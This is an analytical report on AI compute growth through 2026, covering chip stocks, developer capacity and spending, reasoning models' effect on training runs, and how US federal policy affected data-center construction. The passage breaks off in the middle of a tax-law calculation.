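The rows after 2025 are an illustration, not a forecast. Much of the threefold growth in 2025 is a delayed effect of the 2023 surge, though it looks like an acceleration beside the older 2.3x for Nvidia's installed chips. If sales stayed constant at 13.3 million H100e a year, total installed capacity would still grow 1.7x in 2026 and 1.4x in 2027.

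Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. This fits the table so far, whether the figure refers to sales or to the total.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project that published a detailed scenario of AI development, predicted slower growth. It expected the world's stock to grow 2.25x a year and reach 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, compared with 136 million in the illustration. The forecast also started from 10 million H100e, well above the 6.7 million that Epoch AI counts for the end of 2024, so growth has exceeded the forecast by more than the final totals suggest.

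### How much computing power the developers have

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100e.

OpenAI rents most of its chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that each year's new capacity has the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling shortly before. An H100 and its share of the server need about 1,275 watts, or about 1,450 with 14 percent added for other equipment, so a gigawatt runs roughly 690,000 H100s. A Blackwell needs about 2,090 watts but has the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so a gigawatt of Blackwells provides the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s. This is why OpenAI's computing power grew more than fourfold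 in 2025 while its electrical capacity tripled.

The small acceleration in the converted figures, from 3.7x in 2024 to 4.5x in 2025, is probably not real. Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's capacity from its reported cloud spending, which gives 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million a year later. By that estimate, growth slowed from 4.9x in 2024 to 3.2x in 2025. Rounding adds more uncertainty, since OpenAI's "0.2 GW" could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW. The data support little more than the conclusion that capacity grew roughly 4x a year over the two years.

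Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest developers in December 2025, with 90 percent intervals, are:

| Developer | Computing power (H100e) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

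These figures include chips that run finished models for users as well as chips used for research and training. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were in the two Colossus data centers, which outsiders can observe. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are wide because Epoch AI has a fair idea of how many chips their parent companies own, but not of how many go to advertising, recommendations or, at Google, cloud customers.

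Anthropic appears to have grown fastest, from about 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million, or 5.7x. But the earlier estimate is based on cloud spending, while the later one rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. A rival's estimate could be wrong in either direction. At 1.4 GW, Anthropic would have had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet its cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent as large. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them, which could explain the difference. If the earlier estimate is at the top of its interval and the later one at the bottom, growth was only 2.8x.

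Together the five developers had about 6.1 million H100e. That was 38 percent of the world's running chips if installation takes three months, or 51 percent if it takes six. Most of the hardware belongs to others. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the computing power they use.

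### Spending on compute in 2026

For 2026, spending gives a better view of the developers' growth than power does. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compares it with OpenAI's growth of 3x:

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | |
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| 2026 | nearly $40 billion a year (third-quarter rate) | about $50 billion (commitment for the year) |

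The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports and may not cover exactly the same costs as the others.

OpenAI's spending grew 2.4x in 2025, and its commitment implies about 3x in 2026. Because chips get cheaper for the same performance, tripling spending would normally buy about four times the computing power, in line with growth in the two years before. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI are similar, with OpenAI reaching 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, about three times its level a year earlier.

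Anthropic's spending more than tripled in half a year, from around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third. This is the sharpest acceleration in any of the company records, but Anthropic's computing power probably grew less than its spending. Rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30 percent by May. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, which has roughly 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. If the whole payment were for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100e-hour, nearly three times what Epoch AI thinks Anthropic paid in 2024. The actual price is lower because the deal also covers chips in Colossus 2, but Epoch AI suspects that it includes a large premium.

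### The limit on a rising share

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18 percent of the world's running chips at the end of 2025, assuming that installation takes one quarter. If the world's total kept tripling each year, the two companies could grow fourfold a year for about five years before they had little share left to gain. They would reach that limit sooner if the total grew more slowly, as in the earlier illustration. Fourfold growth would then raise their share to 27 percent at the end of 2026, 43 percent a year later and 68 percent at the end of 2028. It could not continue through 2029, because their share would have to pass 100 percent during that year.

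The practical limit should come sooner, because Google, Meta and SpaceXAI need chips for their own models, and banks, drug companies and smaller AI developers will pay to keep theirs. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of chips, fourfold growth would require the world's capital spending on AI to more than double every year. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

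OpenAI already seems to expect somewhat slower growth. It has forecast electrical capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 GW, its capacity would grow about 2.5x a year from the end of 2025, down from a little over 3x.

If the compute used by the largest training run grows 5x a year while the capacity added worldwide grows 2.5x, the run's share of new capacity doubles every year. By Epoch AI's figures, the Nvidia chips installed when GPT-3 came out in 2020 could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at 40 percent utilisation, and GPT-3 used about 0.03 percent of that. The chips installed in late 2024 could perform 4.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, and Grok 3 used between 0.7 and 0.9 percent of that, so the share roughly doubled every year between the two. At that pace, a single run would use about a quarter of a year's output by early 2030.

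A single company is closer to the limit. The 100,000 Blackwells OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra were equivalent to about 14 percent of its capacity at the end of 2025. If its capacity keeps growing 4x a year and its largest runs grow 5x a year without getting longer, that share will rise to about 28 percent after three years. But if OpenAI's capacity could grow only as fast as the world's additions, the share would double every year, and within three years its largest run would need all of the company's chips.

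## Spending and release records: the effect of reasoning models

Reasoning models affected how much of their computing power developers put into a single training run. They made the later stages of training so productive that developers could improve their models without a larger run. They also need more computing for each answer and many experiments to develop, so developers have more uses for chips. Together, these effects would slow the growth of the largest runs while increasing demand for chips. The spending and release records roughly fit this pattern, but they would look much the same if companies had merely become more secretive and earned more money.

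### Why GPT-5 was probably smaller than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) makes the main case for the first effect. OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-number generation of GPT than for the one before. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which was released six months earlier.

The explanation is post-training, which follows the long pre-training stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of a reasoning model's post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, often ones with checkable answers, and the training program makes successful approaches more likely. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Tripling post-training therefore added little to total compute, and with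 the new methods it improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training did.

Epoch AI illustrates the saving with two ways of reaching the same performance:

| Method | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning models | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| With reasoning techniques | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

A developer could then raise post-training spending tenfold, to $20 million, and still spend only a fifth of the original total. That is how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 with less training compute. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, though, and varies with the benchmark.

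Epoch AI thought GPT-4.5 had probably cost slightly less than Grok 4, which cost about $500 million. At Grok 4's cost per operation, even $200 million would buy about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the 6.4 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI had earlier inferred from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* gives the higher figure some support, putting GPT-4.5's pre-training at ten times GPT-4's, or about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would place GPT-4.5 almost on the 4x line.

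GPT-4.5's training compute matters because Epoch AI's argument includes no FLOP estimate for GPT-5. Epoch AI does say that most leading models released since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or less than 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If GPT-5 used 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that would be less than a third of the higher estimate for GPT-4.5 but about the same as the lower one. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much less.

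Another possible reason for a smaller run is that pre-training had stopped improving models, as many people concluded from GPT-4.5's poor reception, but a test by tmychow indicates that it still worked. The test used eight text-only Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months in 2024. Meta's methods probably changed little in that time, so differences in the models' scores should mostly reflect compute. Extrapolating from GPT-4 to a model with ten times the pre-training compute gave a score about equal to GPT-4.5's or slightly lower. However, reinforcement learning had become a cheaper way to improve a model.

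A shortage of chips is another possible explanation. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the old pattern, and OpenAI could not spare enough chips for that in early 2025. But the shortage doesn't explain why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 with fewer chips.

OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. But reinforcement learning requires a model to make many attempts at problems, and each attempt takes more compute with a larger model. It also requires many experiments and a large supply of suitable problems. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had no time for this because Anthropic's models were ahead in coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this affected the decision, since OpenAI could have trained a small model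 to imitate a large one.

### Did larger runs return in 2026?

The saving could only postpone growth. At the old rate of 4.5x a year, training compute grows tenfold in about 18 months, so a developer with a tenfold saving could keep its runs the same size for that long and still match a model trained on the earlier trend.

Reinforcement learning was also growing too fast to stay cheap. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase its compute tenfold every four months. Starting at 1 percent of pre-training, it would match pre-training after eight months:

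| Reinforcement learning relative to pre-training | Effect of tripling it on total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | +2 percent |
| 10 percent | +18 percent |
| 100 percent | +100 percent |

After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected that point to come within not much more than a year. It predicted that training compute would then grow at roughly its old rate again, perhaps briefly, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It also warned that developers might run short of good training data or suitable problems for reinforcement learning.

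The prediction about GPT-6 was almost certainly right. Under assumptions that seem reasonable, training GPT-6 Astra took between 7.6 × 10²⁶ and 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while GPT-4.5 is very unlikely to have exceeded 7 × 10²⁶, even if it was trained in 8-bit arithmetic. Astra also used 36 to 130 times as much compute as GPT-4, which is roughly the hundredfold increase that people had expected from GPT-5.

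It is less clear whether growth returned to its old rate. If GPT-4.5 used 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, OpenAI's training compute grew between 2.3x and 5.4x a year from that model to Astra. That range includes the old trend and rates as low as about half of it.

Measuring from GPT-5 would make training compute appear to accelerate sharply on a chart of OpenAI's main models. If GPT-5 used 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Astra used 12 to 43 times as much 13 months later, but most of that increase would be catching up after an unusually small run.

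It is harder to judge whether reinforcement learning filled the training budget. OpenAI has not published how it divided Astra's compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning, but its figure of more than 100,000 GPUs was for pre-training, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the recovery. The best earlier case is Grok 4, which xAI says had as much pre-training as Grok 3. If the estimates of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 are right, reinforcement learning made up about 30 percent of Grok 4's compute. With the higher estimate for Grok 3, the share is only 8 percent. Both shares are well above the 1 percent that was normal before reasoning models, but they come from subtracting one rough estimate from another and could easily be wrong.

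The shift also reduces the number of FLOP a developer gets from its chips, because during reinforcement learning a model spends most of its time generating attempts, which uses less of a chip's peak speed than pre-training does. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 percent utilisation for pre-training on the export-grade Nvidia chips that Chinese developers use, and 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning. At typical values of 23 and 10 percent, a run that divided its time equally between the two stages would perform 28 percent fewer FLOP than one that spent all of it on pre-training. Growth in training compute would therefore appear to slow a little even if developers used as many chips for as long as before. This effect is much smaller than the errors in the estimates for 2026.

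### How OpenAI's spending shifted toward inference

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute, which includes both experiments and final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Subtracting these figures from OpenAI's total compute spending leaves an estimate for inference:

| OpenAI's compute spending | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
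|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | $5 billion | $9 billion | 1.8x |
| Remainder, mostly inference | $1.8 billion | $7.3 billion | 4.1x |
| Total | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 2.4x |

Inference thus accounts for nearly three-fifths of the increase. This agrees with Epoch AI's conclusion that the split between inference and R&D was roughly even in 2025 and tilted toward R&D in 2024. It also fits an estimate, cited by Transformer, that inference used 44 percent of OpenAI's compute.

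But the 2024 row is uncertain. The press reports behind it listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", the year's share of the cost of equipment used over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period and counted the amortized equipment as $2 billion. Counting it as $1 billion would leave $2.8 billion for inference in 2024, and inference spending would have grown 2.6x instead of 4.1x. R&D spending would have grown 2.3x, so most of the apparent difference between inference and R&D growth depends on an accounting assumption.

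Anthropic's spending leaned more toward R&D. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, which would be about 60 percent of its reported $6.8 billion compute bill that year.

Only a small part of R&D spending goes to the runs that produce released models. Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs for models OpenAI released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025 cost about a tenth of the $5 billion the company spent on R&D compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, basic research and unreleased models.

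Two Chinese developers have since made a check possible. MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their R&D compute spending. Both had published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate what the final runs cost at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. They matched each company's spending with the models it released about three months later:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
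|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share is about 12 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 6 to 24 percent. This figure is too low, because the R&D total still includes the experiments for the Hailuo models. Denain and Wu also point out that chips often sit idle between experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

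These proportions explain how the largest runs and the number of chips can grow at different rates for several years. A developer that raised the share for final runs from 10 to 20 percent could double the size of its largest run without buying more chips. It could also double its chips and use all the new ones for experiments, in which case its training compute would not grow. Something like the second case probably happened at OpenAI in 2025, when R&D spending nearly doubled and its main new model used less compute than the last.

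The figures show how the companies used their computing power, but are weaker evidence of why they acquired it. Companies can switch the same chips between running experiments and serving users from month to month. A company may buy chips for a future training run and use them for inference until it is ready to start, or buy them for inference and find that demand is lower than expected. Some work is both inference and R&D. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model, and so does the use of coding agents by a developer's own engineers. Stewart reported in the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding was soaring. A company could reasonably count such spending as either inference or R&D.

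### Inference capacity has grown faster than arithmetic

In Li's one-year comparison, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The two differ because running a model depends on more than arithmetic, and Li's index also takes into account the speed of memory and of the links between chips. For each new token, the chips have to read both the model's parameters and its stored record of the conversation from memory. Agents often work with very long records, such as the files of a software project, so faster memory and links help them more than extra arithmetic would.

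Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives about 1.8, the improvement in agent capacity for each unit of 8-bit computing power. This improvement comes from chips that are better suited to running agents, and it would exist even if nobody used them for that. Nvidia was already selling Blackwell chips in the last quarter of 2024 and must have designed them before the first reasoning model came out, so the improvement was not a response to reasoning models.

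The amount of text that the world's chips could produce also depends strongly on the task. Epoch AI estimates that the chips available at the end of 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with a model like Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, depending on the length of the requests. If users move from short questions to long agent tasks, demand for chips can therefore grow a great deal even if the number of users stays the same.

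Chip sales might not reveal such an increase in demand. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory still limits production, as Li and Bye note in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), so additional demand mostly raises prices and determines who gets the chips. The 30 percent rise in rental prices by May 2026 is consistent with strong demand. Sales growth of about 2.5x a year, with no acceleration after 2024, therefore doesn't rule out an effect of reasoning models on demand.

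### Why faster progress does not imply faster growth in compute

AI models have improved faster since about the time reasoning models appeared. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI first estimated that the best score had risen about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterward. In September 2026, the estimate was 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Epoch AI also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it tested.

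The date of the change is less certain than its size. Few leading models come out in any one year, so the fitted date of April 2024 could easily be off by several months. That date is five months before the first reasoning model was released. According to Epoch AI, growth in the length of tasks that models can complete sped up by 40 percent in October 2024.

The scores of individual models show that this progress did not require larger runs:

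| Model | Index score | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 3 | 139 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ to 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 142 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | 147 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 | 150 | probably less than GPT-4.5 |

GPT-5's 13-point lead over GPT-4.5 exceeds the margin of error, unlike the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3. GPT-5 got its score with a setting that lets it reason at length before answering. Part of its lead comes from that reasoning, which does not count as training compute.

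A rough calculation suggests that growth in training compute alone would explain the acceleration poorly. Suppose the score rises by the same amount whenever effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, grows by the same factor. If training compute grows 4.5x a year and methods become 3x as efficient each year, effective compute grows 13.5x a year. To double the annual rise in the score, effective compute would have to grow 13.5², or about 182x, a year. If methods still improved 3x a year, training compute would have to grow about 61x a year, which is far faster than any growth in the records.

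The real relation between compute and scores is less regular, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Most of the acceleration must have come from better training methods and longer reasoning when answering. The scores of recent models don't show a hidden increase in training compute. That includes the score of Claude Fable 5.2, whose record of 174 in November 2026 was above the trend for reasoning models.

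### Separating reasoning from other sources of demand

Chatbots started the chip boom before reasoning models existed, and their use has kept growing. OpenAI alone now serves around a billion people, according to Epoch AI. Coding agents became important later. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that they took off in November 2025 and that long agent tasks now dominate the traffic on chips used for inference. It also reports that enterprise spending on agents at OpenAI overtook ChatGPT spending in April 2026.

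These sources of demand affect different parts of the computing needed for inference:

inference compute = users × requests per user × tokens per request × compute per token

More chatbot users raise the first term. Reasoning raises the third, because the model writes out long intermediate steps before answering. Agents raise the second and third, since one instruction can set off hundreds of requests, each with a long history attached. A larger model raises the last. If a company's inference compute grew sixfold while its users doubled and each sent as many requests as before, the remaining threefold growth would have to come from longer requests or larger models.

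Developers count tokens in order to bill their customers, so they could calculate most of these terms, but they rarely publish them. The following records would do most to separate the explanations:

| Source of demand | What should have increased | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Users and requests, with answers of similar length | From late 2022 |
| Reasoning | Tokens per answer for the same users and tasks, and chip-hours spent on reinforcement learning | From September 2024 |
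| Coding agents | Requests per instruction, length of input, and the share of traffic from coding tools | Mainly from November 2025 |
| Revenue growth generally | Compute spending in proportion to sales, whatever the product | After increases in revenue or funding |

Chip contracts would also help show whether reasoning models led developers to spend more. A developer that signed a contract before September 2024 was not responding to the public success of reasoning models, though OpenAI knew about its own research earlier. If orders rose sharply in the months after that date while revenue forecasts stayed the same, reasoning models would be the more likely cause. If orders rose only as fast as expected revenue, expected revenue would be enough to explain the increase.

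The effects of reasoning models and coding agents are the hardest to separate because most coding agents run on reasoning models. Fewer companies would trust an agent with a long task without better reasoning, so some of the demand for agents is an indirect effect of reasoning. A useful study would compare reasoning and non-reasoning models doing the same work at the same price, including how much of each customers buy.

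Comparing companies is another possible test. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) compared the index scores of OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, whereas the more common explanation for its acceleration is that coding agents were helping with the research.

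If reasoning models drove demand for chips, OpenAI's compute should have accelerated first and Anthropic's about a year later. Anthropic's spending did more than triple between the first and third quarters of 2026, shortly after its models began improving faster. But use of its coding agents also began growing rapidly in November 2025, so the timing fits both explanations. OpenAI would be the better test, since its acceleration came a year before the coding boom. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew roughly fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. But OpenAI has disclosed only year-end power figures, so it is impossible to tell whether growth changed after September 2024.

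## Dates, lead times and country comparisons: the effect of government policy

Federal acts have exact dates, and satellite images show roughly when builders broke ground at each large data center. The order of events is therefore easier to establish for policy than for reasoning models. Most of the evidence suggests that policy did not have a large effect by the end of 2026. Builders had started work at five of six leading sites before January 2025, state and local authorities issued most of the permits, and a shortage of chips limited what extra money could buy. The July 2025 tax law is the policy most likely to have had a real effect, but a rough calculation suggests it could have added at most about seven weeks of growth.

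### The federal acts

| Date | Act | How it could affect compute |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2025 | Executive Order 14141 (President Biden) | Offered federal land for AI data centers |
| 20 January 2025 | Executive Order 14148 (President Trump, as are all later acts) | Revoked the 2023 order on AI safety, including its reporting rules for large training runs |
| 20 January 2025 | Executive Order 14156 | Declared an energy emergency, to speed federal approval of power projects |
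| 23 January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | Ordered a review of existing AI rules and a plan within 180 days |
| 13 May 2025 | Withdrawal of the AI diffusion rule | Removed planned limits on chip exports to most countries |
| 4 July 2025 | Public Law 119-21 | Let companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Recommended faster construction and fewer rules, without binding anyone |
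| 23 July 2025 | Executive Order 14318 | Sped up federal environmental reviews for large data centers and replaced Biden's order on federal land |

The January orders removed little that had been limiting compute. The 2023 order had required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government, but it did not limit their size. Executive Order 14179 mainly directed officials to conduct a review and write a plan. Biden's order a week earlier had already supported building AI data centers, so this federal support did not begin with the change of president.

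The US government withdrew the diffusion rule before it was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, so it never limited anyone's purchases. The rule would have required US cloud companies that wanted a general export licence to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Withdrawing it made it easier to send chips abroad. Because chips were scarce, any effect on the US share of total AI computing power would probably have been to lower it.

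The permitting order addresses federal environmental review, which many data centers don't need. A private project on private land is often exempt because no federal agency has to approve it. It normally still needs zoning approval, building permits and an air permit for its generators. A state or county usually issues the air permit under the federal Clean Air Act.

Some federal policies made construction harder. The government put tariffs of 25 percent on steel and aluminium in March 2025, doubled them for most countries in June and added a 50 percent tariff on many copper products in August. The July tax law also ended tax credits for new wind and solar power sooner. But the government exempted chips, and soon servers, from its broad tariffs of April 2025, and these are the most expensive part of a data center. The first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 would have cost about $4.1 billion at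 $37,000 each, out of a total that Epoch AI estimates at $9.1 billion.

### How soon a policy could affect capacity

A policy cannot add to a data center's capacity until a company has responded to it and finished building:

earliest effect = date of the act + time to decide + time to build

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes 2.1 years to build, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range from 1 to 3.6 years. The first buildings at a site can open much sooner. They took about 16 months at New Carlisle and Abilene and less than 8 at Colossus 2. If companies had made their decisions on the day of each act, these build times would give the following dates:

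| Act | First buildings, at Colossus 2's pace | First buildings, at Abilene's pace | A full gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 orders | September 2025 | May 2026 | February 2027 |
| Withdrawal of the diffusion rule | January 2026 | September 2026 | June 2027 |
| July 2025 tax law and permitting order | March 2026 | November 2026 | August 2027 |

At the usual pace, the January orders could have led to some first buildings by the middle of 2026, but the July acts could hardly have led to working data centers before the very end of the period.

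The build times are approximate. Epoch AI counts construction from the first visible land clearing or from local permits, and normally assumes that a building opens 150 days after its roof is complete. It warns that sharp satellite images are sporadic, so construction may have started earlier than recorded. An earlier start would make a policy effect less likely.

The dates for the six sites are:

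| Site | Announced | Work began | First opened | Time to first opening | Approvals and public power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | June 2024 | About May 2024 | August 2024 | About 4 months | County air permit; power from the Tennessee Valley Authority |
| New Carlisle | April 2024 | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 months | State air permits |
| Abilene | July 2024 | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 months | State air permit |
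| Fairwater Atlanta | November 2025, under this name | April 2023 | October 2025 | 30 months | No federal approval identified |
| Prometheus | July 2025, under this name | April 2022 | September 2025 | 41 months | City building permits |
| Colossus 2 | March 2025 | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 months | State air permit in Mississippi, after opening |

A federal decision did matter to Colossus 1. The board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, approved 150 MW of power for the site in November 2024, two months before Trump took office. There is no sign of a comparable federal decision for the other sites.

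Announcement dates are a poor guide to when a project began. Microsoft announced Fairwater Atlanta a month after its first buildings opened, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* dates the land clearing to April 2023. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the land clearing there to May 2024, and one of the site's substations to 2022. According to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, the first building's shell was complete by December 2024, and the developer, Crusoe, ordered ten gas turbine units that month.

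Two sources give different start dates for work at New Carlisle, but both are before the November 2024 election and therefore before the policy. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates land clearing to February 2024, while DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates the start of construction to September 2024.

GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) traces Meta's Prometheus site to a conventional data center project of 2017, which Meta turned toward AI in early 2025. Meta put up weatherproof tents to add capacity quickly. Baxtel's *Meta*, a directory entry for one of the tents, cites city permits that put the start of work on the first row between April and August 2025. By the end of August 2026, four tents were running and supplied about 117,000 of the site's 536,000 H100e.

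Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* also lowers the estimate of the site's capacity in May 2026 from 760,000 H100e, the figure in Epoch AI's June analysis, to 419,000 H100e, because the tents were not yet running. By the new figures, Prometheus never held the record, and New Carlisle held it from December 2025 until Colossus 2 overtook New Carlisle in June.

The date of a site's first groundbreaking doesn't show whether policy affected its later phases, because companies decide on those separately. Epoch AI's dates imply that clearing for Abilene's third and fourth buildings began around January 2025, and Crusoe announced the expansion from two buildings to eight that March. The six added buildings, Colossus 2 and Meta's tents had about 2.6 million H100e in late November 2026, about half of the 5.1 million at the six sites. The lead-time test rules out the 2025 acts as the original cause of most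 of the other half, but for the later phases it shows only that an effect was possible.

Two of the three sites that Epoch AI expected to lead next also predate the policy shift. In Epoch AI's June 2026 data, Meta's Hyperion first appears on 20 December 2024 and QTS Cedar Rapids on 17 January 2025, both still without chips. Google's Goodnight site first appears in May 2025.

### Who gave Colossus 2 its permits

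Colossus 2 is the strongest evidence that policy mattered. Land clearing began on about 28 February 2025, five weeks after the inauguration, and by 19 October the site had 278,000 H100e. It took the record in June 2026. Elon Musk was working for the administration in early 2025, so he had more reason than most to expect a friendly government.

The plan may predate the site. In December 2024 the Greater Memphis Chamber, a local business group, said xAI intended to expand in Memphis to at least a million GPUs. This was a month after the election but before the inauguration, so the date is consistent with either view.

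The project's main need from government was permission to generate electricity. Scientific American reports that the grid could not deliver enough power on xAI's timetable. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that Memphis residents and officials increasingly opposed gas turbines, and that in July 2025 xAI bought a former power plant six miles away in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi regulators allowed xAI to run turbines there for up to a year without an air permit because they considered the turbines portable. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval.

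Mississippi's environmental permit board unanimously approved the permanent permit on 10 March 2026, covering 41 turbines with a total capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, according to *The Factory That Changed Everything*. By then 27 temporary turbines were running, and the first cluster had been open for almost five months. xAI says the review took more than seven months. Campaigners thought it was rushed and complained that the state gave only five days' notice of the meeting, Baxtel reports.

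The only direct federal intervention on these turbines was a restriction. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its standards to require permits for large gas turbines, even for temporary use, according to gentic.news. The turbines in Southaven kept running, and in April the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over them in federal court. A stricter EPA might have shut them down, so federal restraint could have helped xAI.

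But xAI had begun using the same method before the 2025 shift. At Colossus 1 in 2024, when Biden was president, it installed turbines first and got the permit afterward. Shelby County, which includes Memphis, did not require air permits for generators that stayed less than a year. Cleanview reports that aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the site at the peak, compared with the 15 that its permit allowed.

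Federal policy also does not explain why Colossus 2 went up so much faster than its rivals. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* calculates that xAI built in six months what took 15 months at Abilene, although both projects were under the same federal government for most of that time. Colossus 1 opened even faster, four months after the first mobile generators arrived. xAI's methods are a better explanation. The company took over existing buildings, brought in portable turbines and, at Colossus 1, paid for a substation that was finished in 97 days instead of the local utility's usual 12 to 18 months.

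### How much the tax law could have added

The tax law is a more promising explanation because it frees cash at once and requires no new permit. Companies normally deduct the cost of computing equipment over six tax years. Under the previous law, they could deduct 40 percent immediately in 2025 and 20 percent in 2026. Public Law 119-21 raised this to 100 percent for equipment acquired after 19 January 2025, unless the contract was signed earlier.

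Suppose a profitable company buys $100 billion of servers in 2026. Under the old law, it would deduct the immediate 20 percent plus a fifth of the remaining $80 billion in the first year, or $36 billion in all. It can now deduct the whole $100 billion. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, the extra cash in the first year is:

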